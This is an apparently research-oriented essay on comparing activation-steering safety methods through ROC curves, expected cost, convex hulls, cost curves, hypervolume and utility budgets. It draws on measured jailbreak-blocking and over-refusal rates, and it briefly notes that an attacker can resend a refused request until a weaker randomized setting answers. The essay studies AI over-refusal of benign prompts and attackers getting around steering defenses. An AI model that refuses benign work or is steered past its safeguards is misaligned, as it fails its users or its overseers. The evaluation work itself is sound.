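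This plot can compare steering methods with very different controls because strength isn't on either axis. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) compares methods that add a multiple of a vector with methods that rotate the activations by an angle, and has to convert some of their controls to a common angular scale. An ROC plot doesn't need this conversion, just as it doesn't need two classifiers to score payments on the same scale.

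The plot also shows whether a method distinguishes harmful prompts from benign ones. A fixed steering vector shifts the activations of both by the same amount, so any difference has to come from how the model responds. *AlphaSteer* (2025) instead learns a transformation that maps the activations of benign prompts to a steering vector close to zero, so raising the strength changes them little. In its tests, every method blocked more jailbreaks as strength rose, but the other methods tended to lose utility while AlphaSteer kept most of it, so its ROC curve would rise almost vertically.

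### What the two kinds of error cost

Let $\pi$ be the share of prompts that are harmful, $c_M$ the cost of a miss (an unsafe output) and $c_F$ the cost of a false alarm (a spoiled benign request). For a setting with true positive rate $T$ and false positive rate $F$, the expected cost per prompt is

$$E = \pi\,(1-T)\,c_M + (1-\pi)\,F\,c_F$$

Two settings cost the same when the extra misses of one exactly offset the extra false alarms of the other. Setting $E_1 = E_2$ and rearranging gives

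$$\frac{T_2 - T_1}{F_2 - F_1} = \frac{(1-\pi)\,c_F}{\pi\,c_M}$$

The left side is the slope of the line through the two points on the ROC plot. The right side depends only on the developer's circumstances. Points on a line with that slope all have the same expected loss, and lines closer to the top left corner have a lower one. Provost and Fawcett call these iso-performance lines in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*.

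Suppose setting A has a false positive rate of 0.02 and a true positive rate of 0.70, while setting B has 0.10 and 0.95. A miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm. Suppose also that the unsteered model answers every harmful prompt unsafely and every benign one properly. Here are the costs for 10,000 prompts, counting a false alarm as 1:

| Setting | Misses, 1% harmful | False alarms | Cost | Misses, 20% harmful | False alarms | Cost |
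|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 100 | 0 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 0 | 20,000 |
| A | 30 | 198 | 498 | 600 | 160 | 6,160 |
| B | 5 | 990 | 1,040 | 100 | 800 | 1,800 |
| Refuse everything | 0 | 9,900 | 9,900 | 0 | 8,000 | 8,000 |

A's expected loss is about half of B's when 1% of prompts are harmful, and more than three times B's when 20% are. The slope from A to B is 0.25/0.08 = 3.125, so their losses are equal when $(1-\pi)/(10\pi) = 3.125$, which gives $\pi \approx 3.1\%$. At 1%, B is slightly worse than no steering, although it stops 95% of harmful requests, because there are 99 benign prompts it could wrongly refuse for every harmful one.

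The developer doesn't need to know $\pi$ exactly. If harmful prompts make up somewhere between 1% and 2% of traffic, A is the right choice throughout. If the range is 1% to 5%, it includes the tie, and a better estimate would be worth some effort. The choice depends just as much on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. If a miss is 100 times as bad, the tie moves down to 0.3%.

The calculation assumes that the two rates stay fixed while the proportion of harmful prompts changes. This fails if the kind of harmful prompt changes too. In Yu and Moon's table, SLD-max would have a true positive rate of 0.90 on I2P but only 0.66 on Ring-A-Bell. A developer therefore can't use a curve drawn from one prompt set to predict how the method will perform under attack. Judge errors also distort both rates.

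### The convex hull, and flipping a coin between settings

A third setting, C, might have a false positive rate of 0.06 and a true positive rate of 0.80. Neither A nor B dominates it, so it belongs on the Pareto front. But a developer can do better by flipping a coin for each prompt and using A on heads and B on tails. On average, this gives a false positive rate of 0.06 and a true positive rate of 0.825, which dominates C.

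We can reach every point on the straight line between A and B by changing the coin's odds. Drawing such lines around the outside of all the available points, including those for the unsteered model and for refusing every request, gives the ROC convex hull. Provost and Fawcett proved that some corner of the hull has the lowest expected cost whatever the base rate and error costs. A setting below the hull, like C, never has the lowest expected cost.

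Choosing at random between A and B is most useful when a developer sets a limit on errors instead of weighting them. Suppose the developer allows steering to spoil at most 5% of benign requests. B exceeds this limit, while A meets it and stops 70% of harmful requests. Using B for a random 37.5% of prompts and A for the rest meets the limit exactly and stops 79%.

Mixing has a drawback for safety that it doesn't have for sorting payments. Someone whose harmful request fails under B can resend it until the coin selects A. Against a persistent attacker, the mixture is probably no safer than its weaker setting, so the straight lines of the hull overstate its safety. A developer could fix the choice for each user or each prompt, but attackers can open new accounts and reword prompts.

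### Cost curves

Slopes are hard to judge by eye, and an ROC plot doesn't show how much a wrong choice costs. Drummond and Holte (2005), in *Cost Curves*, proposed plotting the cost directly. The horizontal axis combines the base rate and the error costs into one number between 0 and 1:

$$x = \frac{\pi\,c_M}{\pi\,c_M + (1-\pi)\,c_F}$$

The vertical axis is the expected cost as a fraction of the cost of getting every prompt wrong. It equals $(1-T)\,x + F\,(1-x)$, so each setting becomes a straight line. As $x$ goes from 0 to 1, A's line rises from 0.02 to 0.30 and B's falls from 0.10 to 0.05. They cross at $x = 0.24$, which is the same tie as at 3.1% prevalence when a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm. The best setting at each $x$ is the one with the lowest line, and the gap between the lines is the added expected cost of choosing the other.

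The plot also includes "no steering", a line rising from 0 to 1, and "refuse everything", a line falling from 1 to 0. A method is worth using only where it lies below both. Drummond and Holte show how easily researchers can miss this. They approximately reproduced an experiment that had compared ways of training classifiers at cost ratios up to 10:1. On one dataset, the classifiers beat the trivial strategies only for $x$ between 0.28 and 0.75 with one training method, and between 0.25 and 0.82 with another. The 5:1 and 10:1 tests both fell outside these ranges, so always giving the same answer would have done better in those tests than any of the classifiers. Steering papers could easily make the same mistake, since their tables rarely include a base rate, and setting B looks impressive without one.

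### Why the area under the curve can mislead

Researchers often summarize an ROC curve by the area under it (AUC), which equals the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. The AUC makes methods easy to rank, but two methods with the same AUC can have different true positive rates at the false positive rate that matters in practice.

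Provost and Fawcett give an example of two classifiers that rank 100 cases, half of them positive. The first puts 20 positives at the top, the second puts 20 negatives at the bottom, and both order the rest at random. Both have an AUC of 0.70. If their ROC curves belonged to two steering methods, a developer who could accept a false positive rate of 5% would stop 43% of harmful requests with the first and 8% with the second. At a false positive rate of 60%, the first would stop 76% and the second would stop all of them. Few developers would accept spoiling 60% of benign requests, but the AUC gives that part of the curve the same weight as the rest.

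Crossing curves are common among classifiers. Provost and Fawcett describe one study of six medical datasets in which no algorithm had the best curve throughout on any of them, and another in which one algorithm did so on only one dataset out of ten. Steering methods cross too. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) introduced a method called CCS and used it to make three language models express emotions. CCS had the better curve over most of the range, but a rival, Linear-AcT, rose above it on all three models when the text had to stay highly fluent. (These curves use quality ratings from 0 to 100, so they aren't ROC curves, but averaging over them would hide the crossing in the same way.)

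Statisticians also disagree about what AUC measures. Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, argued that AUC has a much more serious problem than crossing curves. Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri, in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, describe his objection as being that AUC is incoherent as an average over different conditions, and they reply with an interpretation that makes it coherent. A developer choosing a steering method can mostly ignore this dispute, because even a coherent average over all conditions includes many that the developer will never meet. A developer who needs an average would do better to assign rough probabilities to the values of $x$ and use them to average the cost, a method that Drummond and Holte credit to Adams and Hand (1999).

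### Eleven refusal directions on one curve

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) come close to drawing an ROC curve for steering in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*. To test whether a language model has one internal direction for refusal or several, they computed 11 steering vectors from prompts that call for different kinds of refusal, such as requests for help with crimes, requests for unqualified professional advice, questions that treat the model as human, and requests with missing information. The vectors were clearly different, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6.

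They then steered with each vector and measured refusal on 100 harmful prompts and over-refusal on 100 benign ones. The main table for Gemma-2-9B uses a strength of $\alpha = 100$, where all 11 vectors look nearly the same. An appendix gives the results at lower strengths. Here are five of the vectors, with over-refusal first and refusal of harmful prompts second, in percent:

| Vector | α = 10 | α = 30 | α = 60 | α = 100 |
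|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treating the model as human | 24, 95 | 38, 95 | 66, 100 | 97, 100 |
| Missing information | 20, 94 | 38, 92 | 47, 94 | 88, 98 |
| Unsupported requests | 22, 89 | 38, 91 | 69, 95 | 96, 99 |
| Help with crimes | 22, 95 | 66, 98 | 100, 100 | 100, 100 |
| Professional advice | 29, 94 | 82, 98 | 100, 100 | 100, 100 |

At $\alpha = 100$, the model refuses at least 88% of benign prompts with every vector, which is close to the top right corner of the ROC plot. Any method that can make a model refuse everything reaches that corner at high enough strength, so similar results there are weak evidence that the methods are alike. At $\alpha = 30$, over-refusal ranges from 38% to 82% across the 11 vectors, while refusal of harmful prompts stays between 91% and 99%. Joad and colleagues acknowledge in the appendix that the curves differ at moderate strength and converge at high strength,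 which produces the near-identical behaviour in their main results.

Vectors that give different results at the same $\alpha$ may still have the same tradeoff, because they may reach the same points on one ROC curve at different values of $\alpha$. We can check this by comparing them at the same over-refusal rate. The vector for treating the model as human reaches 66% over-refusal at $\alpha = 60$, where it refuses all 100 harmful prompts. The vector for crimes reaches 66% at $\alpha = 30$, where it refuses 98. The other vectors refuse between 95 and 98 at similar over-refusal rates. With only 100 harmful prompts, these gaps could easily be due to chance. The data are consistent with the paper's claim of a shared tradeoff, but they don't rule out modest differences.

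The sweep also suggests that the main table uses a poor setting. Joad and colleagues write that they chose the smallest strength that gave at least 90% refusal of harmful prompts while keeping over-refusal below a limit. Ten of the 11 vectors pass 90% at $\alpha = 10$, with over-refusal between 20% and 29%. Accuracy on the 200 prompts falls from 82.5–87% at $\alpha = 10$ to 50–55% at $\alpha = 100$. Using accuracy here amounts to assuming that half of all prompts are harmful and that both kinds of error are equally bad.

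### Where the curve starts

A classifier's ROC curve starts at the bottom left corner because a high enough threshold flags nothing. A steering method's curve starts at the point for the unsteered model, which already gives safe outputs for many harmful prompts and refuses some benign ones.

With this in mind, Joad and colleagues sorted prompts by whether the unsteered model had refused them and took 50 from each of four groups: harmful and refused, harmful and answered, benign and refused, benign and answered. Both curves should therefore start at 50%, and the paper says that they do, but Gemma's over-refusal probably starts well below that. It is at most 29% at $\alpha = 10$, so if it had started at 50%, a push towards refusal would have cut refusals of benign prompts by nearly half. On Llama 3 8B, where the paper does report measurements without steering, the model refused 44% of harmful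 prompts and 26% of benign ones. Without a measured starting point for Gemma, a reader can't tell how much of the roughly 94% refusal rate at $\alpha = 10$ is due to steering.

A weak method can look strong if readers don't know how often the unsteered model is already safe. In Yu and Moon's table, 75% of the images that Stable Diffusion produces from I2P prompts are safe without steering. SLD-weak raises this to 81%, which sounds respectable as a true positive rate, but it removes only 23% of the unsafe images. SP-Guard raises it to 89% and removes 55%. The share of safe outputs is the right number for calculating harm, because the final output is what affects users and victims. The share of unsafe outputs removed better measures what the method contributed. Plotting the unsteered model as a point on the curve lets readers see both.

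### Strength doesn't behave like a threshold

Lowering a classifier's threshold only adds cases to the flagged group, so the true positive and false positive rates can't fall. Steering has no such guarantee, because changing the strength changes the whole output. For example, stronger steering can make a model answer a prompt that it refused at a lower strength.

Joad and colleagues found cases of this when they steered with directions from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many separate features. They write that refusal of both harmful and benign prompts rises steadily with strength, but their results for Llama don't always fit that description. With the direction for missing information, refusal of harmful prompts fell from 97% to 92% and then 77% as strength rose from 1.0 to 1.2, while over-refusal stayed at 95% or more. With the direction for crimes at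 a strength of 1.2, the model refused 98% of benign prompts but only 59% of harmful ones, which is much worse than refusing at random.

Yang and colleagues found that some weak interventions improved scores on tasks unrelated to the steering target, so a curve can improve on both axes at first. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) describes earlier work in which some concepts were "anti-steerable", meaning the vector produced the opposite of the intended effect.

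The convex hull is less affected when a curve doubles back, because it treats each setting as a separate point, regardless of the order of strengths, and drops settings that are worse than a mixture of others. But the area under such a curve is not well defined, and a developer can't assume that raising the strength will fix a safety problem, or guess the results at $\alpha = 20$ from those at 10 and 30. Papers should therefore label each point with its strength.

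### Partial losses

ROC analysis counts each response to a benign prompt as either fine or spoiled, but steering can also make a response only slightly worse. Joad and colleagues had three people label responses to 450 prompts as refusals or not, and the labelers disagreed on about 11%. In one disputed response, to a question about killing bed bugs, the model said it couldn't give specific pest control advice, then offered general information.

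A cut-off turns such grades into a yes or no, but the choice of cut-off can determine which method looks better. Suppose one method makes every benign answer 10% worse, and another ruins 10% of answers and leaves the rest unchanged. The first method's false positive rate is 100% with a strict cut-off and zero with a lenient one, while the second's is 10% with either. A related problem arose in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, which considered only strengths at which fluency and prompt adherence both scored above 85 out of 100. Tightening that requirement affected some methods more than others.

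Averaging avoids the cut-off. Give each benign prompt a loss between 0 (as good as without steering) and 1 (useless), and use the average loss $\ell$ in place of the false positive rate:

$$E = \pi\,(1-T)\,c_M + (1-\pi)\,\ell\,c_F$$

The equal-cost lines, the hull and the cost curves still work, because the average loss of a mixture is the weighted average of the two losses. The two methods in the example are now equal. A developer who thinks one ruined answer is worse than ten slightly weaker ones can give large losses extra weight before averaging.

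Many utility measures in steering papers are averages or can be converted to averages. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) varies a method's strength and plots toxicity against accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and against perplexity on Wikipedia text, which measures how poorly the model predicts ordinary writing. Accuracy is an average over questions, and the logarithm of perplexity is also an average. Neither measures how many benign requests a method spoils, so the developer still has to decide how much a lost point of accuracy matters.

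### FID belongs to the whole set of images

CLIP score is an average over images, so it can replace the false positive rate in the same way. FID can't, because it is defined only for a whole set of images and so doesn't measure the effect on any individual user.

FID also behaves differently when we mix two settings. Suppose images had only one feature, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across real images. FID would then be the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. A setting that always produces −1 has an FID of 1 + 1 = 2, and so does a setting that always produces +1. But an even mixture of the two has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so its FID is 0.

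*Be More Diverse than the Most Diverse* (Rezaei, Farnia and Li, 2024) found a milder version of this effect with real models. Mixing the output of five generators of human faces gave an FID of 170.1, compared with 185.1 for the best generator alone. Mixing adds variety, which improves FID even though the individual images stay the same. Mixing two strengths of one steering method would probably improve FID less, because their images are more alike than those of five different models.

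FID is convex, so the FID of a mixture of two settings is at most the weighted average of their FIDs. The straight line between the settings is therefore a pessimistic but still useful estimate. In the sweep by Chang and colleagues, the fixed negative prompt at scale 15 had an attack success rate of 5.3%, a CLIP score of 0.296 and an FID of 136. Using their VLM-guided method at scale 25 for 62% of requests and the fixed prompt at scale 20 for the rest would give the same attack success rate and a CLIP score of 0.298. Finding the exact FID would require new measurements, but sampling error aside, it would be at most 68, half that of the single setting.

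## How should whole tradeoff curves be compared?

An ROC curve compares two error rates, but a steering method can fail in more than two ways. A steered image model might stop producing nudity but still produce gore, and it might also follow prompts less closely and draw worse faces. Everson and Fieldsend (2005), in *Multi-class ROC analysis from a multi-objective optimisation perspective*, addressed a similar problem for classifiers with more than two classes. With $Q$ classes there are $Q(Q-1)$ ways to mistake one class for another, so three classes give six error rates. They defined the ROC surface as the Pareto front over all these rates.

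Dominance depends only on which value is better on each measure, so a Pareto front can also include FID, which isn't an error rate. But the definition so far covers only single operating points, and a method with adjustable strength has many.

### Dominance between sets

*Performance Assessment of Multiobjective Optimizers* (Zitzler, Thiele and colleagues, 2002) defines how to compare optimisation algorithms, which, like steering methods, produce a range of tradeoffs instead of one answer. Applied to steering, the definition excludes any setting of a method that another setting of the same method dominates. Method A is then better than method B if, for every remaining point of B, A has a point at least as good on all measures, and the two sets of points aren't identical. If neither set is better and they aren't identical, the methods are incomparable.

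The definition allows the two sets to share points, which matters for steering because every method's curve starts at the unsteered model. Zitzler and colleagues also define stricter relations that require A to beat every point of B, but two steering methods would almost never satisfy them.

Methods whose curves cross are incomparable, and researchers who want a ranking anyway usually turn to a number.

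### What a single number can show

If one operating point is safer and another is more useful, neither dominates, but any single score that gives them different values will rank one above the other. A higher score therefore can't be taken to mean that a point dominates. Zitzler and colleagues proved more generally that if one point's scores are all at least as good as another's exactly when it is at least as good on every measure, there must be at least as many scores as measures.

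For sets of points, the result is more drastic. No finite list of numbers, with each number computed from one set alone, can show in every case whether one set is better than another. The proof is a counting argument:

1. Draw a line through the space of results on which no point dominates any other. Every collection of points from this line is then a possible tradeoff curve.
2. If the list of numbers worked, any two different collections would need different lists.
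3. There are more collections of points on a line than there are lists of $k$ real numbers, for any finite $k$. Some collections must therefore share a list, which contradicts step 2.

This theorem has limited relevance to steering because it depends on allowing sets of unlimited size, and a real sweep has perhaps a dozen settings. If set size is limited, a single number can encode the whole set by interleaving the digits of all the coordinates, but that number would be useless as a score.

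At best, a higher score for curve A than for curve B shows that B isn't better than A, and the two may still be incomparable. Some popular scores don't show even that, including one that measures the distance to the nearest best achievable point. Suppose lower is better on both measures and the best achievable points are (1, 0) and (0, 10). The point (2, 5) beats (3, 9) on both measures, but (3, 9) gets the better score because it is 3.2 away from its nearest best achievable point, while (2, 5) is 5.1 away.

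### Hypervolume and its reference point

Hypervolume avoids this mistake. It is measured from a reference point with poor values on every measure. Each operating point dominates the box between it and the reference point, and the hypervolume is the total area a method's boxes cover, counting overlaps once, or the total volume when there are three or more measures. Zitzler and colleagues knew of no other single number that is always higher for A when A is better than B.

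When the methods are incomparable, the winner can depend on the reference point. Suppose safety and utility both run from 0 to 1, with higher being better. Method A has settings at (0.80, 0.95) and (0.95, 0.70), and method B has one at (0.88, 0.88). From a reference point of (0.5, 0.5), the areas are

$$A = 0.30\times0.45 + 0.45\times0.20 - 0.30\times0.20 = 0.165, \qquad B = 0.38\times0.38 = 0.144$$

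and A wins. From (0.75, 0.65), they are

$$A = 0.05\times0.30 + 0.20\times0.05 - 0.05\times0.05 = 0.023, \qquad B = 0.13\times0.23 = 0.030$$

and B wins.

Each point in the plane can represent a developer's requirement, such as "safety of at least 0.85 and utility of at least 0.80". A method meets the requirement if one of its settings is at least that good on both. If all requirements between the reference point and (1, 1) are equally common, hypervolume measures how many of them a method meets. With the reference point at (0.5, 0.5), A meets 66% of them and B meets 58%. With it at (0.75, 0.65), A meets 26% and B meets 34%. Many of the requirements that only A meets are lopsided, such as safety of 0.94 with utility of 0.55, and the second reference point excludes them. The reference point should therefore be the worst safety and utility that the intended users would accept, and authors should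 choose it before they see the results.

The unmodified model is a poor reference point for steering. *APEX* (2026) used it to compare ways of training Stable Diffusion 3.5 towards four goals: legible text, human preference, freedom from distortion and aesthetic appeal. A model trained only for legible text raised text accuracy from 0.59 to 0.92 but got a hypervolume of zero, because its distortion score fell from 4.07 to 4.06 and its aesthetic score from 5.39 to 5.32. A zero is defensible there, since the training was meant to improve all four. But steering nearly always reduces utility, so nearly every steering method would also get zero unless the reference point allowed for some loss of utility.

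The size of a hypervolume advantage is also hard to interpret. The new training method in *APEX* had a hypervolume of 4.49, against 0.41 for training with fixed weights, although the fixed-weight model rendered text more accurately (0.88 against 0.83). Each method had one operating point, so its hypervolume is the product of its improvements on the four goals. On the other three goals, the new method's improvements were 1.5, 2.1 and 4.4 times as large as the fixed-weight model's. Most of the elevenfold difference comes from multiplying these three ratios.

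Adding measures can also inflate volume scores. Everson and Fieldsend calculated that with six error rates, random guessing would dominate about 92% of the total volume, a score of 0.92 out of 1. They therefore counted only the volume beyond what random guessing achieves. Steering papers with many measures could similarly subtract the volume that the unsteered model already dominates.

Hypervolume also depends on how many settings a sweep includes, since an extra setting can raise it but never lower it. A fair comparison therefore needs equally fine sweeps. If B's sweep had also included settings that scored (0.83, 0.92) and (0.92, 0.80), its hypervolume from (0.5, 0.5) would have been 0.170, which is more than A's.

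### Rescaling an axis

Multiplying an axis by a constant, such as by reporting CLIP scores as 31 instead of 0.31, doesn't change which method has the larger hypervolume. Every area changes by the same factor, as long as the reference point is scaled too.

Measuring safety on a nonlinear scale can change which method wins. From a reference point of (0.75, 0.60), B beats A by 0.036 to 0.033. But we might instead measure safety by the negative base-10 logarithm of the unsafe rate, because we consider going from 10% to 5% as big an improvement as going from 20% to 10%. A then beats B by 0.094 to 0.089, because A's second setting has an unsafe rate of only 5%. Both scales are reasonable, and choosing between them means deciding how much the last few unsafe outputs matter.

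Authors can also change the winner by accident if they rescale each axis so that the worst method in the table gets 0 and the best gets 1. This makes the worst values the reference point. If those values are 0.75 for safety and 0.65 for utility, B beats A. Adding a poor third method at (0.5, 0.5) would move the reference point there and put A ahead, though A and B haven't changed.

### Comparing methods in pairs

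Zitzler and colleagues proved limits on scores computed from one method at a time, but a score computed from two methods together can show whether one is better than the other.

We can also measure the area that only A dominates and the area that only B dominates, as Everson and Fieldsend proposed for classifiers whose ROC surfaces cross. In the example, the area that only B dominates is 0.014 from either reference point. It consists of requirements for safety between 0.80 and 0.88 together with utility between 0.70 and 0.88. The area that only A dominates shrinks from 0.035 to 0.007 as the reference point moves closer. Reporting both areas is more useful than reporting the two hypervolumes, because it shows that each method meets some developers' requirements that the other can't.

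The epsilon indicator needs no reference point. It measures how far A falls short of matching everything B offers. When higher is better, its additive version is

$$I(A,B) = \max_{b\in B}\;\min_{a\in A}\;\max_i\,(b_i - a_i)$$

The shortfall of a point $a$ of A against a point $b$ of B is the gap on the measure $i$ where $a$ is furthest behind. For each $b$, we take the smallest shortfall over all points of A, and $I(A,B)$ is the largest of these. If $I(A,B)$ is zero or less, A matches or beats every point of B.

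In the example, A's closest match to (0.88, 0.88) is (0.80, 0.95), which is 0.08 short on safety, so $I(A,B) = 0.08$. B is 0.07 short of A's first point on utility and 0.07 short of A's second point on safety, so $I(B,A) = 0.07$. Both values are positive, so the methods are incomparable. A developer who switches from B to A need lose no more than 0.08 on either measure, and one who switches from A to B need lose no more than 0.07.

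This version treats 0.01 of safety as equal to 0.01 of utility. If we double the utility scale, $I(B,A)$ rises to 0.14 while $I(A,B)$ stays at 0.08. The main version in Zitzler and colleagues uses ratios instead of differences, so changing the units doesn't affect it. But the ratio depends on whether we count safe or unsafe outputs. For example, safe rates of 88% and 80% differ by a factor of 1.1, but the corresponding unsafe rates of 12% and 20% differ by a factor of 1.67.

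Pairwise scores also multiply quickly. Comparing $t$ methods takes $t(t-1)$ of them, so the 23 methods in SteerScope would need 506.

### Matched utility budgets

A developer who knows how much utility loss they can accept can compare how safe each method gets within that limit, and doesn't need to compare whole curves.

In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) compared methods this way on a different task, removing a concept such as gender from a model's internal representations while preserving a related one such as profession. To measure what remained, they trained a new classifier to predict the concept from the edited representations. "Leakage" is the classifier's accuracy minus the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer, so zero is ideal. Many of the methods remove more of the concept with each step. For each method, they chose the step with the least leakage among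 those that lowered accuracy on the related concept by at most 1, 3, 5 or 10 percentage points.

They ran this on 39 text settings (13 language models with three concepts each). Here is the average leakage in percentage points, with the number of settings in which the method stayed within budget in brackets:

| Method | Budget 1 | Budget 3 | Budget 5 | Budget 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.3 (38) | 18.6 (39) | 18.6 (39) | 18.6 (39) |
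| AmbCE++ | 5.7 (20) | 9.8 (30) | 10.0 (32) | 9.8 (33) |
| MANCE+ | 1.4 (38) | 1.0 (39) | 0.7 (39) | 0.6 (39) |
| MANCE++ | 1.6 (33) | 0.0 (37) | 0.0 (38) | 0.0 (39) |

(LEACE is an older method that makes a single linear edit. MANCE+ and MANCE++ are two versions of the new method, which keeps each edit close to representations that occur naturally. AmbCE++ is MANCE++ without that constraint.)

In the AmbCE++ row, average leakage rises from 5.7 to 9.8 with the larger budget because ten more settings entered the average, and AmbCE++ leaks more in those. In any one setting, a larger budget can only reduce leakage, since it allows more steps to choose from. Avitan and colleagues call the number in brackets "coverage" and rightly insist that readers consider it together with the average. A low average over a few easy settings is weaker evidence than the same average over all 39.

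Coverage also changes which version looks best. At a budget of 1 point, MANCE+ has both lower leakage and higher coverage than MANCE++. At a budget of 3 points, MANCE++ has much lower leakage but fails in two settings where MANCE+ succeeds.

The comparison with the strongest older method, Obliviator, is less clear because two tables in the paper show different results for it. With a budget of 1 point, Obliviator has zero leakage and a coverage of 13 in one table, but a leakage of 4.3 and a coverage of 39 in the other, with zero or near-zero leakage in 13 settings. The first table may include only the settings where Obliviator removed the concept completely. If so, its low coverage in that table doesn't mean that it exceeded the budget in the other settings. Avitan and colleagues also chose the best step using the same test data they report, which probably makes the methods with many steps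 look slightly better than they are.

Including strength zero in every sweep avoids the coverage problem. The unsteered model loses no utility, so it is always within budget. A method that can't meet the budget at any other strength then gets the unsteered model's unsafe rate, which is the rate a developer with that budget would get. Each method's results can then be averaged over the same settings.

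Comparing methods at one utility budget isn't enough when their curves cross. In the sweep by Chang and colleagues, the VLM-guided negative prompt is safer if steering is allowed to lower the CLIP score by up to 0.005, but the fixed prompt is safer if the limit is 0.02. Authors can also set a maximum unsafe rate and report the utility that each method keeps.

### Moving a quality gate

Some language-model papers set a minimum quality instead of a maximum loss, such as the gate of 85 out of 100 for fluency and prompt adherence in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*. In two of its four tests, the paper reports each method's strongest effect among the strengths that pass this gate. It acknowledges that 85 is arbitrary and repeats the analysis with other gates. These are the average percentage increases in how strongly the text expresses a personality trait or an emotion,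 relative to the unsteered model:

| Method | Personality: 75 | 80 | 85 | 90 | Emotion: 75 | 80 | 85 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 33 | 29 | 29 | 17 | 340 | 331 | 321 | 276 |
| Linear-AcT | 24 | 24 | 24 | 25 | 161 | 161 | 161 | 158 |
| PCA | 23 | 22 | 20 | 14 | 292 | 274 | 249 | 201 |
| CAA | 22 | 20 | 18 | 18 | 274 | 263 | 236 | 180 |

(CAA is contrastive activation addition, and PCA steers along the directions in which activations for the target concept vary most.)

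For emotions, CCS leads at every quality gate, and its advantage over PCA grows from 48 points to 75 as the gate tightens. For personality, CCS leads up to a gate of 85, but Linear-AcT overtakes it at 90. Linear-AcT mostly produces mild effects with high quality, so a stricter gate excludes few of its settings.

That reversal is partly due to coverage. At a gate of 90, Linear-AcT has no acceptable strength for one of the five traits on Gemma, so its average there covers only four traits, while CCS's covers all five. A stricter gate can only remove settings, so the rise in Linear-AcT's average from 24 to 25 suggests that a hard trait dropped out.

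When the paper applies gates to the concepts in AxBench, it handles coverage differently, keeping only the concepts for which every method passes. This is fair to each method, but the sample shrinks quickly. All 50 concepts remain at a gate of 1.2 out of 2, but only 11 at 1.6 and none at 1.7. CCS's lead over the next-best method falls from 186 percentage points at a gate of 1.0 to 4 points at 1.6. Only CCS keeps its rank throughout, although the paper states that the order of the methods stays the same. For example, PCA overtakes Linear-AcT at 1.6.

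### Scores that combine safety and utility

AxBench's own score is the harmonic mean of three ratings from 0 to 2, for concept expression ($c$), relevance to the instruction ($r$) and fluency ($f$). For each answer it equals

$$H = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/r + 1/f}$$

or zero if any rating is zero. This is sensible for a steering benchmark. A fluent, relevant answer that ignores the concept would get 1.33 out of 2 from an ordinary average, even though steering achieved nothing, while its harmonic mean is zero.

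But the formula contains value judgements that users may not share. Ratings of (1, 2, 2) and (2, 1, 2) both give 1.5, so a half-expressed concept counts the same as a half-relevant answer. The score also favours consistency. If every answer gets (1, 2, 2), the average score is 1.5. If half the answers get (2, 2, 2) and the other half get (0, 2, 2), the average ratings are the same but the average score is only 1.0. And a high combined score can hide a tradeoff. When 23 people rated answers for *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, CCS had a high combined score and expressed the concept better than its rivals, but it did worse on fluency and relevance.

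Saha, Anguluri and Gaur (2026), in *To Erase, or Not to Erase*, propose a similar score for image models. Their Balanced Erasure Utility Score (BEUS) converts attack success (ASR, in percent) and FID to scales where higher is better, and takes the harmonic mean:

$$x = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{ASR}}{100}, \qquad y = \frac{1}{1+\ln(1+\mathrm{FID})}, \qquad \mathrm{BEUS} = \frac{2xy}{x+y}$$

They proved that BEUS always improves when either attack success or FID improves and the other stays the same. It therefore never contradicts dominance between two points. Applying the formula to some of their results for nudity, with Ring-A-Bell as the attack, gives these scores:

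| Model | Attack success (%) ↓ | FID ↓ | BEUS ↑ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 89.92 | 14.23 | 0.147 |
| UCE | 34.19 | 14.55 | 0.380 |
| RACE | 11.42 | 20.38 | 0.385 |
| STEREO | 3.11 | 16.71 | 0.408 |
| RECE | 8.66 | 14.91 | 0.411 |
| AdvUnlearn | 3.10 | 15.82 | 0.412 |
| PARSE | 2.70 | 14.24 | 0.421 |

PARSE, the method that Saha and colleagues introduce, dominates the other five edited models here, so it is the best even without BEUS. The order of the rest depends on the formula. RECE ranks above STEREO because its FID is 1.8 lower, although nearly three times as many attacks succeed against RECE. UCE and RACE have almost the same score, although three times as many attacks succeed against UCE.

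Differentiating BEUS gives the exchange rate behind these rankings. A one-point increase in FID cancels out a reduction in attack success of

$$\frac{100\,x^2}{1+\mathrm{FID}}$$

percentage points. With an FID of 14.23, this is 6.6 points when almost no attacks succeed, but only 1.6 points when half of them do. So the safer a model already is, the more BEUS penalises a loss of image quality. Some developers would agree with that, but a developer who considers each remaining unsafe image a serious harm would not, and nothing in the final score alerts them to it.

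The 0-to-1 scale is also less intuitive than it looks. A method that stopped every attack and left the model's FID unchanged would score only 0.423, because a score of 1 requires an FID of zero.

### Choosing a comparison

Some tasks still require a single score. Software that tunes a method automatically needs one number to maximise, and a company has to release its product at one setting. Zitzler and colleagues also accept single scores for choosing between incomparable sets, as long as researchers specify the preferences built into the scores. Expected cost is usually a better single score than a harmonic mean, because the developer has to write down the share of harmful prompts and the cost of each kind of error, and anyone who disagrees can change those values.

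Different purposes call for different comparisons:

| Purpose | Comparison | What authors need to state |
|---|---|---|
| Show that a new method makes an old one unnecessary | Dominance between sets | Measures and settings tested |
| Choose a method when the acceptable loss is known | Safety at matched utility budgets | Budgets and coverage |
| Show which users each of two methods suits | Both curves, with pairwise areas or the epsilon indicator | Scale of each axis |
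| Rank many methods for users with varied needs | Hypervolume | Reference point, axis scales and number of settings |
| Tune a method or choose one setting | Expected cost or another combined score | Exchange rate between safety and utility |

For a typical steering paper with room for only one comparison, the best choice is probably to compare methods at three or four matched budgets. The results show where the curves cross, and developers can skip the budgets that don't apply to them.

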